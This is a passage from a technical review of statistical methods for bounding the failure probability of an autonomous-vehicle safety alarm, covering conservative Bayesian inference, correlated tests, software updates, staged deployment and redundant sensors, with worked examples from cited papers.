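Littlewood and Wright assume in their calculation that the repair leaves the failure probability unchanged. This is cautious if the repair works, because the true probability is then lower than assumed, but not if the repair introduces a new fault, which could make the software much worse. They acknowledge this problem but don't solve it.

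### Separate probabilities for false and missed alarms

So far, a failure has meant any wrong answer. Salako and Muhammad (2026) ask whether the kind of wrong answer matters. In their model, each of the alarm's decisions is a false alarm with probability P, a missed alarm with probability Q, or correct with probability 1 − P − Q. The claim is still about the total probability of a wrong answer, P + Q.

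If reviewers recorded k₁ false alarms and k₂ missed alarms, the probability of the record is P^k₁ × Q^k₂ × (1 − P − Q)^(n − k₁ − k₂). If they recorded only the total number of failures, k, the probability is (P + Q)ᵏ × (1 − P − Q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which depends on P and Q only through their sum.

The assessor again has some prior confidence that the total is at or below the engineering target. The assessor may believe only that the total can't be below some value, or may have evidence that P and Q each have a floor. Combining these two kinds of floor with the two kinds of record gives four theorems.

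| | Floor on the total only | Separate floors for P and Q |
|---|---|---|
| Error types not recorded | Theorem 1 | Theorem 2 |
| Error types recorded | Theorem 3 | Theorem 4 |

Under the stated beliefs, each theorem gives the lowest possible posterior confidence in the bound. As before, the worst-case prior has two points, but each point is now a pair of values for P and Q. One is the pair within the target that makes the record least likely, and the other is the pair beyond the bound that makes the record most likely.

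### Their two scenarios

Both scenarios concern a safety monitor in a self-driving car. The assessor is 90% confident in a target of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ failures per decision and believes neither P nor Q can be below 10⁻¹⁵. Salako and Muhammad adapted these figures from the earlier work on road deaths and call them illustrative.

In the first scenario, the monitor makes no errors. All four theorems then require the same number of decisions for any given bound, because the probability of a perfect record, (1 − P − Q)ⁿ, depends on P and Q only through their sum.

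In the second scenario the monitor has just reached 95% confidence in a bound when it makes its first error. The question is how many correct decisions it then needs to regain that confidence. After a record of about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, the answers are very different:

- About 9 × 10⁹ more are enough if nobody recorded the type of error.
- About 10¹³ are necessary if someone did and each type has its own floor.
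- No finite number is enough if someone recorded the type but the assessor has a floor only for the total.

At ten decisions a second, one car would take over 30,000 years to make 10¹³ decisions, so this test is impractical. The same calculation for our alarm gives more realistic numbers. The table assumes a floor of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each type, so the total floor stays at one in a billion.

| Correct decisions before the failure | Bound they supported | More decisions needed, type not recorded | More decisions needed, type recorded |
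|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.0000085 | 1.06 million | 1.30 million |
| 1 million | 0.0000017 | 3.7 million | 10.9 million |
| 10 million | 0.0000011 | 0.96 million | 103 million |

With our assessor's budget, recording the type makes little difference. After 10 million decisions, it multiplies the additional testing by more than 100.

The reason is that an alarm can meet its target in different ways. If the recorded failure was a false alarm, the worst prior puts the 90% on an alarm whose failures are almost all missed alarms, with false alarms at their floor. Such an alarm explains a false alarm poorly, however long the record. If the type is unknown, the same alarm explains the failure much better, because the failure could have been a missed alarm, so leaving out the type removes evidence against that alarm.

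### The belief behind the infinite case

Confidence can never recover after a failure when the assessor has a floor for the total but none for each type. The stated beliefs then allow a prior that puts all 90% on an alarm that sometimes misses dangers but can never raise a false alarm. A single false alarm rules out this alarm, so the 90% drops to zero and all the remaining weight lies above the bound. Further correct decisions can't help, because zero multiplied by any likelihood is zero. If the failure is a missed alarm instead, the worst prior puts the 90% on an alarm that sometimes raises false alarms but can never miss a danger.

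As with the earlier worst priors, the assessor doesn't have to hold this belief. Nobody could hold it in advance, because it depends on which error occurs first.

Whether the belief is reasonable depends on the design. An error of 3 m in the measured gap can cause either a false alarm or a missed alarm, so an assessor who knows about such errors has no reason to rule out either. But developers can set the threshold so cautiously that every error should be a false alarm. If 90% confidence in an alarm rests on that argument, one missed alarm refutes the argument, and the assessor should start again.

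In other cases, the requirement is infinite because the assessor has left out something they know. They can fix this by finding evidence for separate floors. Suppose that no comparable alarm has missed fewer than 1 in 10,000 dangers, and that 1 decision in 1,000 calls for an alarm. Together, these give a floor of one missed alarm in 10 million decisions. Salako and Muhammad advise anyone who isn't willing to rule out lower values to check how much the conclusion changes when they reduce the floor, possibly to zero, where the requirement becomes infinite again.

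### When nobody recorded the types

An old log may contain only the number of failures. Salako and Muhammad handle this by calculating the worst-case confidence for every possible split between false and missed alarms and reporting the lowest result. With k failures, there are k + 1 splits to check.

This is safe because, for any one prior, the confidence calculated without types is a weighted average of the confidences for the possible splits, so at least one split must give a confidence as low or lower. The lowest confidence over all splits and all permitted priors can't be higher than what the assessor would have calculated from the complete log.

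Suppose our alarm has two failures of unknown type in 100,000 decisions, and each type has a floor of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The bound is 0.000257 if there was one failure of each type and 0.000273 if both were of the same type, so the assessor should report 0.000273. Ignoring the types gives 0.000257, which is slightly too optimistic.

The split can matter more if the floors differ. Suppose the floor for missed alarms is 10⁻⁷, as calculated above, and the floor for false alarms is still 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. After a single failure, the bound is 0.000075 if it was a missed alarm and 0.000133 if it was a false one. The claim of 1 in 10,000 (0.0001) therefore holds only if the failure was a missed alarm, and an assessor who doesn't know the type must treat the claim as unsupported. With so few failures, it would be worth checking the recordings to find out the type.

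The remedy doesn't work if the assessor has a lower bound only for the total, because every split then gives zero confidence.

Missing information about driving conditions can cause the same kind of optimism. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, gives an example of five cars that drove a total of 500 miles across five driving conditions without an accident. Confidence in the cars rose under a model that ignored the conditions but fell under one that included them, because the cars had driven unusually often in the most dangerous condition. In the second model, the estimated share of future driving in that condition rose from 10% to about 23%, and the expected accident rate rose from 2.3 to 2.5 per 1,000 miles.

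The example depends on treating the test miles as evidence of where the cars will drive in future. An assessor who knows that the testers chose difficult routes on purpose should keep the original estimated shares. With those shares, the expected rate would have fallen to about 2.0.

Popov also found that conservative Bayesian inference could give more optimistic results than the detailed model if it ignored the conditions. Salako and Muhammad reply that the method would have been conservative if it had included the conditions. The method's guarantee covers every prior that fits the stated beliefs, but only for the data and statistical model the assessor used.

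### What the model leaves out

The model doesn't account for labelling errors, although a single one can change the bound considerably. If a reviewer recorded our alarm's only failure by mistake, the bound should be 0.0000085 instead of 0.000125. If the reviewer missed a second failure, it should be about 0.00026.

The model also adds false and missed alarms together without weighting them by severity, so a needless warning counts as much as a missed pedestrian. In the example with unequal floors, the claim still held after a missed alarm but not after a false one, only because the assessor had assumed that some missed alarms were inevitable. Salako and Muhammad say that their method could be extended to measures such as the share of dangers detected, but they don't provide the theorems.

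The model also leaves out near misses and gradual loss of performance, because it treats every decision as either right or wrong. An alarm that sounds just in time counts the same as one that sounds with seconds to spare. Salako and Muhammad suggest future research on bounds for how quickly a safety system acts.

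## Correlated tests, software updates and new roads

The bounds so far assume that the alarm's decisions are independent and that neither the software nor the driving conditions change after the test. In practice, one approaching car can produce dozens of nearly identical decisions, developers keep updating the software, and operators move into new cities. Test results are still useful in these cases but usually support a weaker claim.

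### One approaching car, thirty decisions

Our alarm makes 30 decisions during a three-second encounter with an approaching car. It may get all 30 wrong if low sun hides the car from the camera, and will probably get all 30 right if the camera sees the car clearly, so the last 29 decisions add little information to the first.

Suppose the assessor checks 100,000 decisions from 3,333 encounters of this kind and finds no failure. If the encounters are independent, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.0009 on the share of encounters that contain a failure. The bound per decision then depends on how many decisions the alarm gets wrong in an encounter that contains a failure.

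| Wrong decisions in an affected encounter | Effective sample size | 95% bound per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.00003 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.0003 |
| 30 | 3,333 | 0.0009 |

The effective sample size is the number of independent decisions that would give the same bound. For a failure-free test, it equals the number of decisions tested divided by the average number of failures in an affected encounter. In the last two rows, the test no longer supports the claim that the system fails less than once in 10,000 decisions.

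A test without failures can't show how long failures last, so the cautious assumption is that they last for the whole encounter. The simplest remedy is to count encounters instead of decisions and state the claim per encounter. Alternatively, the assessor can spread the testing over many more encounters by picking decisions at random from months of driving.

Encounters on the same trip can also be related, because they share the weather and the route. Trips are closer to independent, but there are fewer of them. At ten decisions a second, 100,000 consecutive decisions cover only about 17 ten-minute trips. If none of these trips contains a failure, the assessor can claim only that failures occur on fewer than about 16% of trips.

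A random sample of decisions represents the log it came from, but the log may not represent future driving. Suppose the alarm fails only in a haze that occurs on one day in 50, and gets 1% of its decisions wrong on those days. Its overall failure probability is then 1 in 5,000, twice the claimed limit. A log from 20 randomly chosen days has a 67% chance of including no hazy days, and checking every decision in such a log would reveal no failures.

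### When a perfect record becomes suspicious

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes several causes of clustered failures. A vehicle that enters a situation its software can't handle tends to stay in it for a while, and one failure can corrupt the software's internal state, making another more likely.

Their model has two unknowns. One is the failure probability x, and the other is λ, the probability that the decision after a failure also fails. If λ equals x, decisions are independent. If λ is larger, failures cluster. The probability of n decisions without a failure is

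(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ) × x/(1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹.

When x is small, this is about the same as for n × (1 − λ) independent decisions. Failures come in runs that average 1/(1 − λ) failures, so a λ of 29/30 gives runs that average 30 and the same effective sample size as the last row of the table.

If λ is 1, the formula reduces to 1 − x for any n. The decisions are either all right or all wrong, so those after the first add no information. No real alarm behaves like this, but a test can produce the same record if all its situations are easy or if the reviewers overlook every failure.

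An assessor who can't rule this out can include the doubt in the conservative Bayesian calculation. Let φ be the prior probability that decisions are positively correlated. As before, θ is the prior confidence in the target t, and b is the claimed bound. If φ is no larger than 1 − θ, the worst prior puts all of this doubt at λ = 1 with a failure probability just above the bound, and the posterior confidence after n correct decisions is

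θ × (1 − t)ⁿ / [θ × (1 − t)ⁿ + (1 − θ − φ) × (1 − b)ⁿ + φ × (1 − b)].

The last term doesn't shrink as n grows. The table shows the result for our alarm, with 90% prior confidence that it meets the target of one failure in a million and a claimed bound of one in 10,000.

| Correct decisions | Confidence if decisions are independent | Confidence with 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 95% |
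| 100,000 | Over 99.99% | 98.8% |
| 1 million | Over 99.99% | 97% |
| 3 million | Over 99.99% | 82% |
| 10 million | Over 99.99% | 0.4% |

With 1% doubt, confidence peaks after about 68,000 decisions and then falls. At first, the correct decisions are mainly evidence against the alarm failing often and independently. But even an alarm that just meets its target should fail about once in a million decisions, so it has only a 5% chance of getting 3 million right. An easy test or a careless reviewer would produce that record almost every time, so eventually a flawed test becomes the more likely explanation.

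Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found the same rise and fall with complete priors. They compared three assessors whose average estimate of the failure probability was 1 in 10,000 and who each gave positive correlation a 5% chance. Confidence at first stayed close to the result for independent tests, then peaked and fell towards zero. Doubts about negative correlation, where failures and successes tend to alternate, made no noticeable difference.

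A small increase in doubt about independence can raise the bound abruptly. After 100,000 correct decisions, our alarm's bound is 0.0000085 with no doubt, 0.00001 with 1% doubt and 0.00003 with 4%. With 5% it jumps to 0.14, because that much doubt alone keeps confidence in any small bound below 95%. In Salako and Zhao's example with 100,000 failure-free tests, a doubt of only 0.35% raises a 99% confidence bound from 0.000047 to about 0.1.

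The assessor can remove this doubt with evidence about the test, but not with more correct decisions. The assessor can show that the decisions came from many separate days and that reviewers notice failures deliberately placed in the recordings. If this evidence justifies believing that runs of failures average no more than 30 decisions, confidence after 10 million correct decisions is above 99.99% instead of 0.4%.

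Salako and Zhao note that a few failures can also help, because a record with both failures and successes rules out perfect correlation. Confidence can then eventually approach certainty, but each failure greatly increases the testing required. Software that might be perfect, unlike our alarm, avoids the problem because it could produce an endless record without failures.

Salako and Muhammad extended the analysis to the two kinds of error with a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next decision depend only on the last one. Its three states are a correct answer, a false alarm and a missed alarm. If the first decision is correct with probability Θ, and a correct decision follows another with probability Θ₁, the probability of a failure-free record of n decisions is Θ × Θ₁ⁿ⁻¹. A long failure-free record is therefore strong evidence about Θ₁ but provides little evidence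 about Θ, the overall accuracy that the assessor wants to bound.

In the example, the target is one failure in 10,000 decisions and the claimed bound is one in 100. Assuming independence always gives the most optimistic result. With any doubt about independence, confidence in the bound rises and later falls towards zero as the number of decisions grows. The results with and without doubt agree for longer when the assessor is more confident in both independence and the target. An assessor can therefore repeat the calculation with several levels of doubt and rely on the simpler model, which assumes independence, if the conclusion holds for all of them at the planned number of decisions. Neither this chain nor the simpler model covers failures that recur every evening or every winter, because both assume that the correlation stays the same.

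### A new software version or a new city

Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the period between significant changes in the software or the environment. Discarding all earlier test results after every change would be safe but wasteful, since the old version's record is some evidence of the new version's reliability.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much evidence one software version's driving record provides about the next version. They treat the fatality rates of the old version, A, and the new version, B, as two unknowns and add one belief, the assessor's confidence that B is no worse than A. In their example, A has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to show with 95% confidence that it matches human drivers. B must now meet the same standard.

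| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Fatality-free miles needed with B |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The last row looks paradoxical. Version B needs more than twice the 69 million miles that version A needed, even though B is probably no worse and A has a perfect record.

The worst prior explains why. With 90% prior confidence that A meets its target and 80% confidence that B is no worse, the prior's weight lies at three points:

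- 70% where both versions just meet the target
- 10% where both are just bad enough to make the claim false
- 20% where A is almost perfect and B is just bad enough to make the claim false

A's 69 million miles roughly halve the second weight but leave the third unchanged, because an almost perfect A would have produced the same record. Confidence in B is therefore only 74% when its test begins, compared with 90% for A. That is odds of 2.8 to 1, which B's test must multiply by 6.8 to reach 19 to 1. A's test had to multiply its starting odds by only 2.1. The formula gives 177 million miles for B's test, which Zhao and colleagues report as about 170 million.

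The assessor's strong belief in the target applies only to version A. The assessor is 80% confident that B is no worse than A, which leaves a 20% chance that B is worse, possibly much worse. If the assessor also had direct evidence that gave 90% confidence that B meets the target, 69 million miles would be enough even without A's record. Developers should therefore collect direct evidence about the new version, as well as evidence that the change was an improvement.

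Driving version A for longer reduces the miles B needs, but only up to a point. At 80% confidence, B needs at least about 160 million miles however far A has driven. At 99%, B needs no miles of its own once A has driven about 93 million, but it needs some again once A passes about 14 billion. A record that long suggests that A is far better than its target, which makes the most likely case one where A is almost perfect but B isn't.

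The calculation is the same for a move from one city to another. The next table uses it to show how many decisions the new version of our alarm must get right to support each claim, given that the old version got 100,000 right.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Claim of 1 in 10,000 | Claim of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None |
| 99% | None | 11,000 |
| 95% | 2,100 | 85,000 |
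| 80% | 18,000 | 218,000 |
| No use of the old record, but 90% confidence in the target | 7,500 | 83,000 |

For the weaker claim, a new test is practical in every row. For the stronger claim, the old record saves a lot of work only if the assessor is almost certain that the update did no harm.

### Improvements that hold however good the old version was

Version A's good record can lower confidence in B only because the model allows B's advantage to disappear when A is very safe. In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) rule this out by making a stronger assumption, that B is no worse than A with the stated probability however safe A turns out to be. They call this assumption unconditional improvement.

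Assuming that B is at least as safe as A is reasonable if, for example, B is A with an independent safety monitor added. Unless the monitor causes harm, B can fail unsafely only where A would have failed too. A separately developed replacement, even from a team whose products are usually better, could still be worse than an exceptionally good A.

With unconditional improvement, extending A's failure-free record no longer reduces confidence in B. As that record grows, the lowest confidence that B meets the bound approaches the assessor's confidence in the improvement, for example 99%, even before B has driven. Once it is close to that level, further driving with A adds almost nothing.

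The argument doesn't apply to every change to our alarm. An extra monitor that can only add alarms can't cause more missed alarms, but it can cause more false ones, and our claim covers both kinds of error. Retraining the network could make either kind more common, because a network that gets better at recognising cyclists may get worse at recognising motorcycles.

### Evidence across frequent updates

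Small doubts add up when software changes often. If each update independently has a 99% chance of being no worse than the version before, there is only a 90% chance that none of ten updates made the alarm worse. At that confidence, the new version needs about 9,200 correct decisions to support the claim of 1 in 10,000. An assessor who ignores the old record but is 90% confident that the new version meets its target needs 7,500. After ten updates, the old record may therefore be less useful than direct evidence about the current software.

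An assessor can often reuse the recordings and labels even when the old results no longer count. Under RSS, the right answer depends on the gap and speeds at the moment of the decision, so the assessor can run the new software on the old sensor data and compare its answers with the existing labels. This tests the new version on all 100,000 decisions without new labels. But if the developers have trained on these decisions or used them to choose between versions, the result will be too optimistic. The developers should therefore never see the recordings, and the assessor should regularly replace some of the recordings.

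Recent research aims to update safety claims continuously. *CUBICS* (2026) keeps a separate failure probability for each driving situation and updates it as evidence arrives. It combines Bayesian statistics with subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses the same logic to update a safety argument while the system is running. Separate probabilities make it easier to see which evidence a change affects, but they leave less data for each situation. If the 100,000 decisions fall equally into 20 situations, a failure-free test can lower the bound for each situation only to 0.0006.

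### Starting with a small fleet

Some evidence about a new vehicle can come only from using it. A staged deployment begins with only a few cars and adds more over time. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how fast the fleet can grow while the chance of an accident in the next period stays below a chosen limit.

The assessor starts with some confidence that the cars have no fault that could cause an accident. After a period without accidents, the conservative method gives a "confidence horizon", which is how much more the cars can drive with a high enough chance of no accident. The horizon is the amount of driving so far multiplied by a constant that depends on the assessor's initial confidence.

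| Further driving, as a multiple of past driving | Prior confidence needed for a 95% chance of no accident |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

A short forecast needs much less prior confidence than a long one. For a forecast 100 times as long as the driving record, nearly all the confidence has to come from evidence collected before the cars started driving.

Bishop and colleagues give an example with 80% prior confidence and a required 90% chance of no accident. The multiple is then 3, so the fleet can drive up to three times as far as it has already driven without an accident. One test car drives 10,000 km in its first month without an accident, so three cars can drive in the second month. If they have no accidents either, nine cars can drive in the third. If those nine also have none, the fleet has driven 13 car-months without an accident, which allows another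 39, or 4.3 months for nine cars.

The prior belief in this example is that the accident rate is at most one per 100 million km, rather than zero. The difference is negligible over the first 100 car-months, because cars with exactly this maximum rate would have only about a 1% chance of an accident in that time.

The horizon is shorter in calendar time if the fleet keeps growing. With a multiple of 5, a year of driving by a fixed fleet supports five more years. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, total driving grows with the square of time, so it reaches six times its first-year total after √6 ≈ 2.45 years, and the horizon after the first year is only 1.45 years. After five years of such growth, the horizon is about 7.2 years, but quadrupling production at that point cuts it to 4.5 years.

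These results assume that accidents on different trips or miles are independent and equally likely, and that the software and the way people use the cars stay the same. They also assume that all cars drive about the same amount. A growing fleet can easily break these assumptions when it expands to harder streets or receives new software. The company must then argue that the earlier driving still counts as evidence, for example with the two-version model.

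The first month is the hardest to justify because there is no driving record yet. With 80% prior confidence, the worst-case chance of an accident in that month is 20%, and other road users share this risk without having agreed to it. A supervising driver can reduce the risk but not eliminate it. The 10% limit applies to each stage separately, so the total risk over several stages can exceed 10%.

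Strigini argues that the method limits the risk to the public, while the company still risks having to recall or ground its fleet if its confidence was misplaced. Critics of staged deployment reply that a short accident-free record can't justify exposing more people, and that each expansion should depend on a complete safety case. The prior confidence can be wrong, and Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as systems whose costly safety assessments failed badly.

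Starting with a few cars reduces the harm from such a mistake. If the cars actually cause an accident every 10,000 km, one test car will cause about one in its first month, while 1,000 cars would cause about 1,000. This is a good reason to prefer a staged release to an immediate full one, but putting even the first car on the road still requires strong evidence from simulation, closed tracks and verification.

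### Detecting that conditions have changed

The operational profile can change even if the software and the city stay the same. Strigini distinguishes regular cycles, such as day and night or summer and winter, from lasting trends, such as a growing share of self-driving cars in traffic. He suggests three responses: making predictions that remain valid under some change, monitoring the profile and adjusting the predictions, and using separate arguments for changes that are probably improvements.

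The assessor monitors the profile by comparing the tags in recent logs with the shares assumed in the claim, which needs no adjudication. Suppose the alarm is again used on wet nights and fails at the earlier rates of 1 in 10,000 in dry daytime and 1 in 100 on wet nights. A quarter of driving is at night and one night in five is wet, so wet nights make up 5% of use.

In a new month, 10 of the 30 nights are wet, which raises the share to 8.3% and the failure probability from about 0.0006 to 0.0009. The 10,000 tagged moments come from only those 30 nights, and with an unchanged climate there is a 6% chance that at least 10 would be wet. The month was riskier, but it is weak evidence that future months will be. Consecutive nights also tend to have similar weather, which weakens the evidence further. An assessor who treats the moments as independent would calculate a change of 15 standard errors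 and could mistake it for proof of a new profile.

The assessor can calculate in advance how much the conditions of use can change before the claim becomes false. A claim that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 becomes false when wet nights exceed about 9% of use. The operator could then restrict driving on wet nights, or the assessor could recalculate the failure probability with the new share of use in each condition and issue a weaker claim. Wiesbrock also proposes re-evaluating existing test results in this way, using a model that assigns a probability to each condition in the operational design domain.

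Reweighting works only if the failure rate within each class stays the same. If electric scooters become common and the tags don't distinguish them from bicycles, the recorded share of each class won't change even if the alarm misses every scooter. The assessor should also track how often the alarm sounds and how often the network receives unusual inputs, and add new tags when either changes.

Regularly checking a random sample of decisions can catch changes that all these signals miss, but only slowly. If the alarm's failure probability rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, the first monthly check of 10,000 decisions has a 37% chance of finding no failures. The chance of having found at least one reaches 95% after three monthly checks.

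## From component errors to vehicle safety

Our alarm makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour. A failure probability of 0.00001 per decision means 0.36 wrong decisions an hour, or about one every 83 miles at 30 miles per hour. If each wrong decision caused a crash, the car would crash 12,000 times per million miles, compared with Waymo's figure of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles for human drivers.

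The real crash rate could be far lower than 0.36 an hour. Wrong decisions cluster, and if they come in runs of 30, they affect only one encounter every 83 hours. Many are also harmless. A false alarm on an empty road only makes the ride less comfortable, and a missed alarm behind another car matters only if that car then brakes hard and the main channel doesn't respond by itself.

The alarm's error rate doesn't put an upper limit on crashes either. Even a perfect alarm can't prevent crashes that happen because the brakes fail, the fallback channel steers badly or another driver runs a red light. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that their per-decision bounds have no calibrated link to miles, hazard rates or severity. To supply that link, an assessor needs to know how often the car encounters a hazard, how often the component fails to deal with it, and how often that failure leads to a crash.

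### A bound from obstacles and distance errors

In *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) work through this calculation for a deliberately simple car. It drives at a constant speed along a straight, single-lane road where stationary obstacles sometimes appear. The perception software repeatedly estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the car brakes fully as soon as an estimate falls below a threshold.

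Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 25 m to stop and brakes when it estimates that an obstacle is within 45 m. It then has 20 m in which to start braking in time. At ten estimates a second, it makes one every 2 m, or ten over that distance. It hits the obstacle only if all ten are above 45 m. Even the last estimate, made when the obstacle is 25 to 27 m away, must therefore be at least 18 m too long. Safety also depends on the braking distance. On a slippery road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop, so even perfect estimates wouldn't prevent a collision.

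Successive errors are probably related, because the same glare can affect all ten estimates, but the assessor doesn't know how strongly. Vaicenavicius and colleagues therefore assume the worst, which is that whenever the most reliable of the ten estimates is too long, so are the other nine. The chance of hitting an obstacle is then at most the error probability of that one estimate, and the bound for the vehicle is

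collisions per km ≤ obstacles per km × probability that the estimate is too long.

In one of their examples, the target is less than one collision per 100,000 km. If there is less than one obstacle per 100 km, and the estimate is too long in less than 1 approach in 1,000, the collision rate is below 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 per km, which meets the target. With 95% confidence in each figure, confidence in the result is at least 90%, because the 5% doubts about the two figures add up.

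The method can require far less data than a direct road test. For a stricter target of one collision per million km, with 90% confidence, the researchers calculate that about 15,900 perception samples and 26,500 km of surveyed road would be enough. (Each part would have an 80% chance of success if the true error probability and obstacle frequency were half their limits.) A direct road test would take 2.3 million km without a collision.

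However, at that obstacle frequency a car would need to drive about 32 million km to encounter 15,900 obstacles by chance. The reduction in driving therefore depends on staging the obstacles, and the researchers suggest doing this in designed laboratory experiments. Someone then has to judge whether a staged obstacle is as hard to detect as a strip of tyre on a real road at dusk. As with the alarm's log, the samples must also include moments when the software reports no obstacle.

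An advantage of the method is that after a software update, the assessor has to repeat only the perception test, because the survey of obstacles remains valid. The main omission is needless braking, which the example treats as harmless. The researchers acknowledge that it can injure passengers or cause a rear-end collision, and that including it would require a model of the traffic behind the vehicle.

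### Showing that a target is not met

If the bound is above the target, the car may still be safe, because the worst-case assumption may be too pessimistic. To show that the car misses the target, Vaicenavicius and colleagues make assumptions that favour the car. They treat successive errors as independent, although one overestimate probably makes the next more likely, and they allow one extra estimate in the buffer. If every estimate has at least a probability q of being too long and the buffer contains k estimates, the chance of hitting an obstacle is at least qᵏ⁺¹.

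Suppose there is one obstacle per 100 km and each estimate is too long 30% of the time. The target is again 0.00001 collisions per km.

| Estimates in the buffer | Lowest collision rate per km | Highest collision rate per km |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00027 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.00000002 | 0.003 |

With two estimates, the car misses the target by a factor of 27 even under the favourable assumptions. With ten estimates, the collision rate could be anywhere from 500 times better than the target to 300 times worse. To narrow this range, the assessor would have to record whole approaches and measure how often the errors persist, because testing more single images wouldn't narrow it.

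### Redundant sensors and shared causes

Mobileye's argument for redundant sensing depends on errors being nearly independent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want safety-critical perception errors to occur less than once in a billion hours. These errors are either missed dangers or "ghosts", which are detections of dangers that don't exist. Their design has three subsystems that use different technologies, and a situation counts as dangerous if at least two classify it that way.

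Suppose each subsystem has a probability of at most p per hour of missing a danger, and at most p per hour of reporting a ghost. The combined system makes either error only if two subsystems make the same one at the same time. If their errors were independent, a given pair would do so with probability at most p². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for some dependence by multiplying this by a constant c. There are three pairs and two types of error, so the total probability of an error is at most 6cp².

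If c is 1, the target requires p to be about 0.000013, or one error of each type per 77,000 hours. By the rule of three, showing this for each subsystem would take about 230,000 hours without an error, which is consistent with the paper's figure on the order of 100,000 hours. Testing the combined system directly would take 3 billion hours.

Now suppose that fog or darkness occasionally defeats two subsystems at once, in addition to their independent errors.

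| Shared failures | Total errors per hour | Multiple of the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000000001 | 1 |
| One per billion hours | 0.000000002 | 2 |
| One per 100 million hours | 0.000000011 | 11 |
| One per 10 million hours | 0.0000001 | 101 |
| One per million hours | 0.000001 | 1,001 |

Even in the last row, shared failures are rare. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drove ten hours a day would have one every 100 days, and these failures would raise each subsystem's rate of missed dangers by less than a tenth. Yet they would make the system a thousand times worse than its target. Making the subsystems more accurate wouldn't help unless it also removed the shared cause.

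The recorded data can't rule this out. If no two subsystems failed together in 230,000 hours, the assessor could claim only that a pair fails together less than once in 77,000 hours. With c equal to 1, the argument requires that this happen less than once in 6 billion hours. The assessor therefore has to base the case for independence on knowledge of how the sensors work.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that radar works well in bad weather but can be confused by metal objects, while cameras handle metal objects well but struggle in bad weather. They concede that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to detect objects that aren't there, because its pulses reflect off particles in the air. They add that the car would slow down in heavy fog, so a needless emergency stop wouldn't be dangerous. This is plausible, but fog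 also weakens laser pulses, so the lidar and the camera can both miss a distant pedestrian. Darkness should be less of a problem for this pair because lidar supplies its own light.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues make the more careful claim that once the weather and the scene are known, the remaining errors of camera and lidar should be at most weakly related. Even then, the errors can be strongly related overall. Suppose two sensors err only in fog, which covers 1% of driving hours. If each errs in a fraction p of all hours, it errs in a fraction 100p of foggy hours. Even if their errors in fog are independent, both err in 0.01 × (100p)² = 100p² of all hours, so c is 100.

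Neither group reports measurements of how often camera, radar and lidar errors coincide, so c remains a judgement. Developers could estimate it for common errors. If the camera and the lidar each miss 1% of pedestrians in the same recordings, and both miss the same 0.05%, c is 5. But the rare errors that lead to crashes may have different causes, and c could be much higher for them.

### Retraining the main channel

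A similar multiplication appears to give the accident rate for a main channel with a checker. If the main channel creates one hazard per 1,000 hours and the checker prevents 99% of the resulting accidents, the product is one accident per 100,000 hours. Both figures take much less testing to estimate than the accident rate, and it seems that developers could reuse the checker's figure after retraining the main channel.

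Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call this solution "illusory". A checker's coverage, the share of hazards it handles, depends on which hazards the main channel creates. Retraining may remove mostly errors that the checker would have caught anyway. The table gives an invented example, with numbers per million km.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
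|---|---|---|
| Hazards of which the checker stops 99% | 90 | 10 |
| Hazards of which the checker stops 20% | 10 | 12 |
| All hazards | 100 | 22 |
| Accidents | 8.9 | 9.7 |
| Coverage | 91% | 56% |

The main channel now creates 78% fewer hazards, but the car has more accidents. An assessor who reused the old coverage would have predicted about two accidents instead of 9.7.

Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in simulation. A neural network controlled a car directly from camera images, and a separate monitor used lidar to detect obstacles and trigger emergency braking. They saved the network at several stages of training and ran each version through the same scenarios without the monitor. They then replayed the recorded trips with emergency braking enabled only in the last two seconds before each crash, because an earlier false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met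 the hazard. The coverage was the fraction of these crashes that the monitor prevented.

They found that improving the network could make the monitor less effective. Further training could even make the network safer on its own but the whole car less safe. The network was at an early stage of training, so the experiment shows that the effect exists but not how common it is in a mature system. The replay method also excludes accidents caused by the monitor. For example, a better-trained network might learn bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely but that make the monitor brake hard in front of other traffic.

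The same problem affects our alarm, because one of its inputs is the trajectory that the main channel proposes. The main channel is therefore part of the alarm's operational profile. If developers retrain the main channel, the alarm's failure probability can change even if its own software stays the same. An assessor who has checked 100,000 decisions made with the old main channel then needs either a new sample or a reason to believe that the new channel creates similar situations.

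### Recent monitors for learned components

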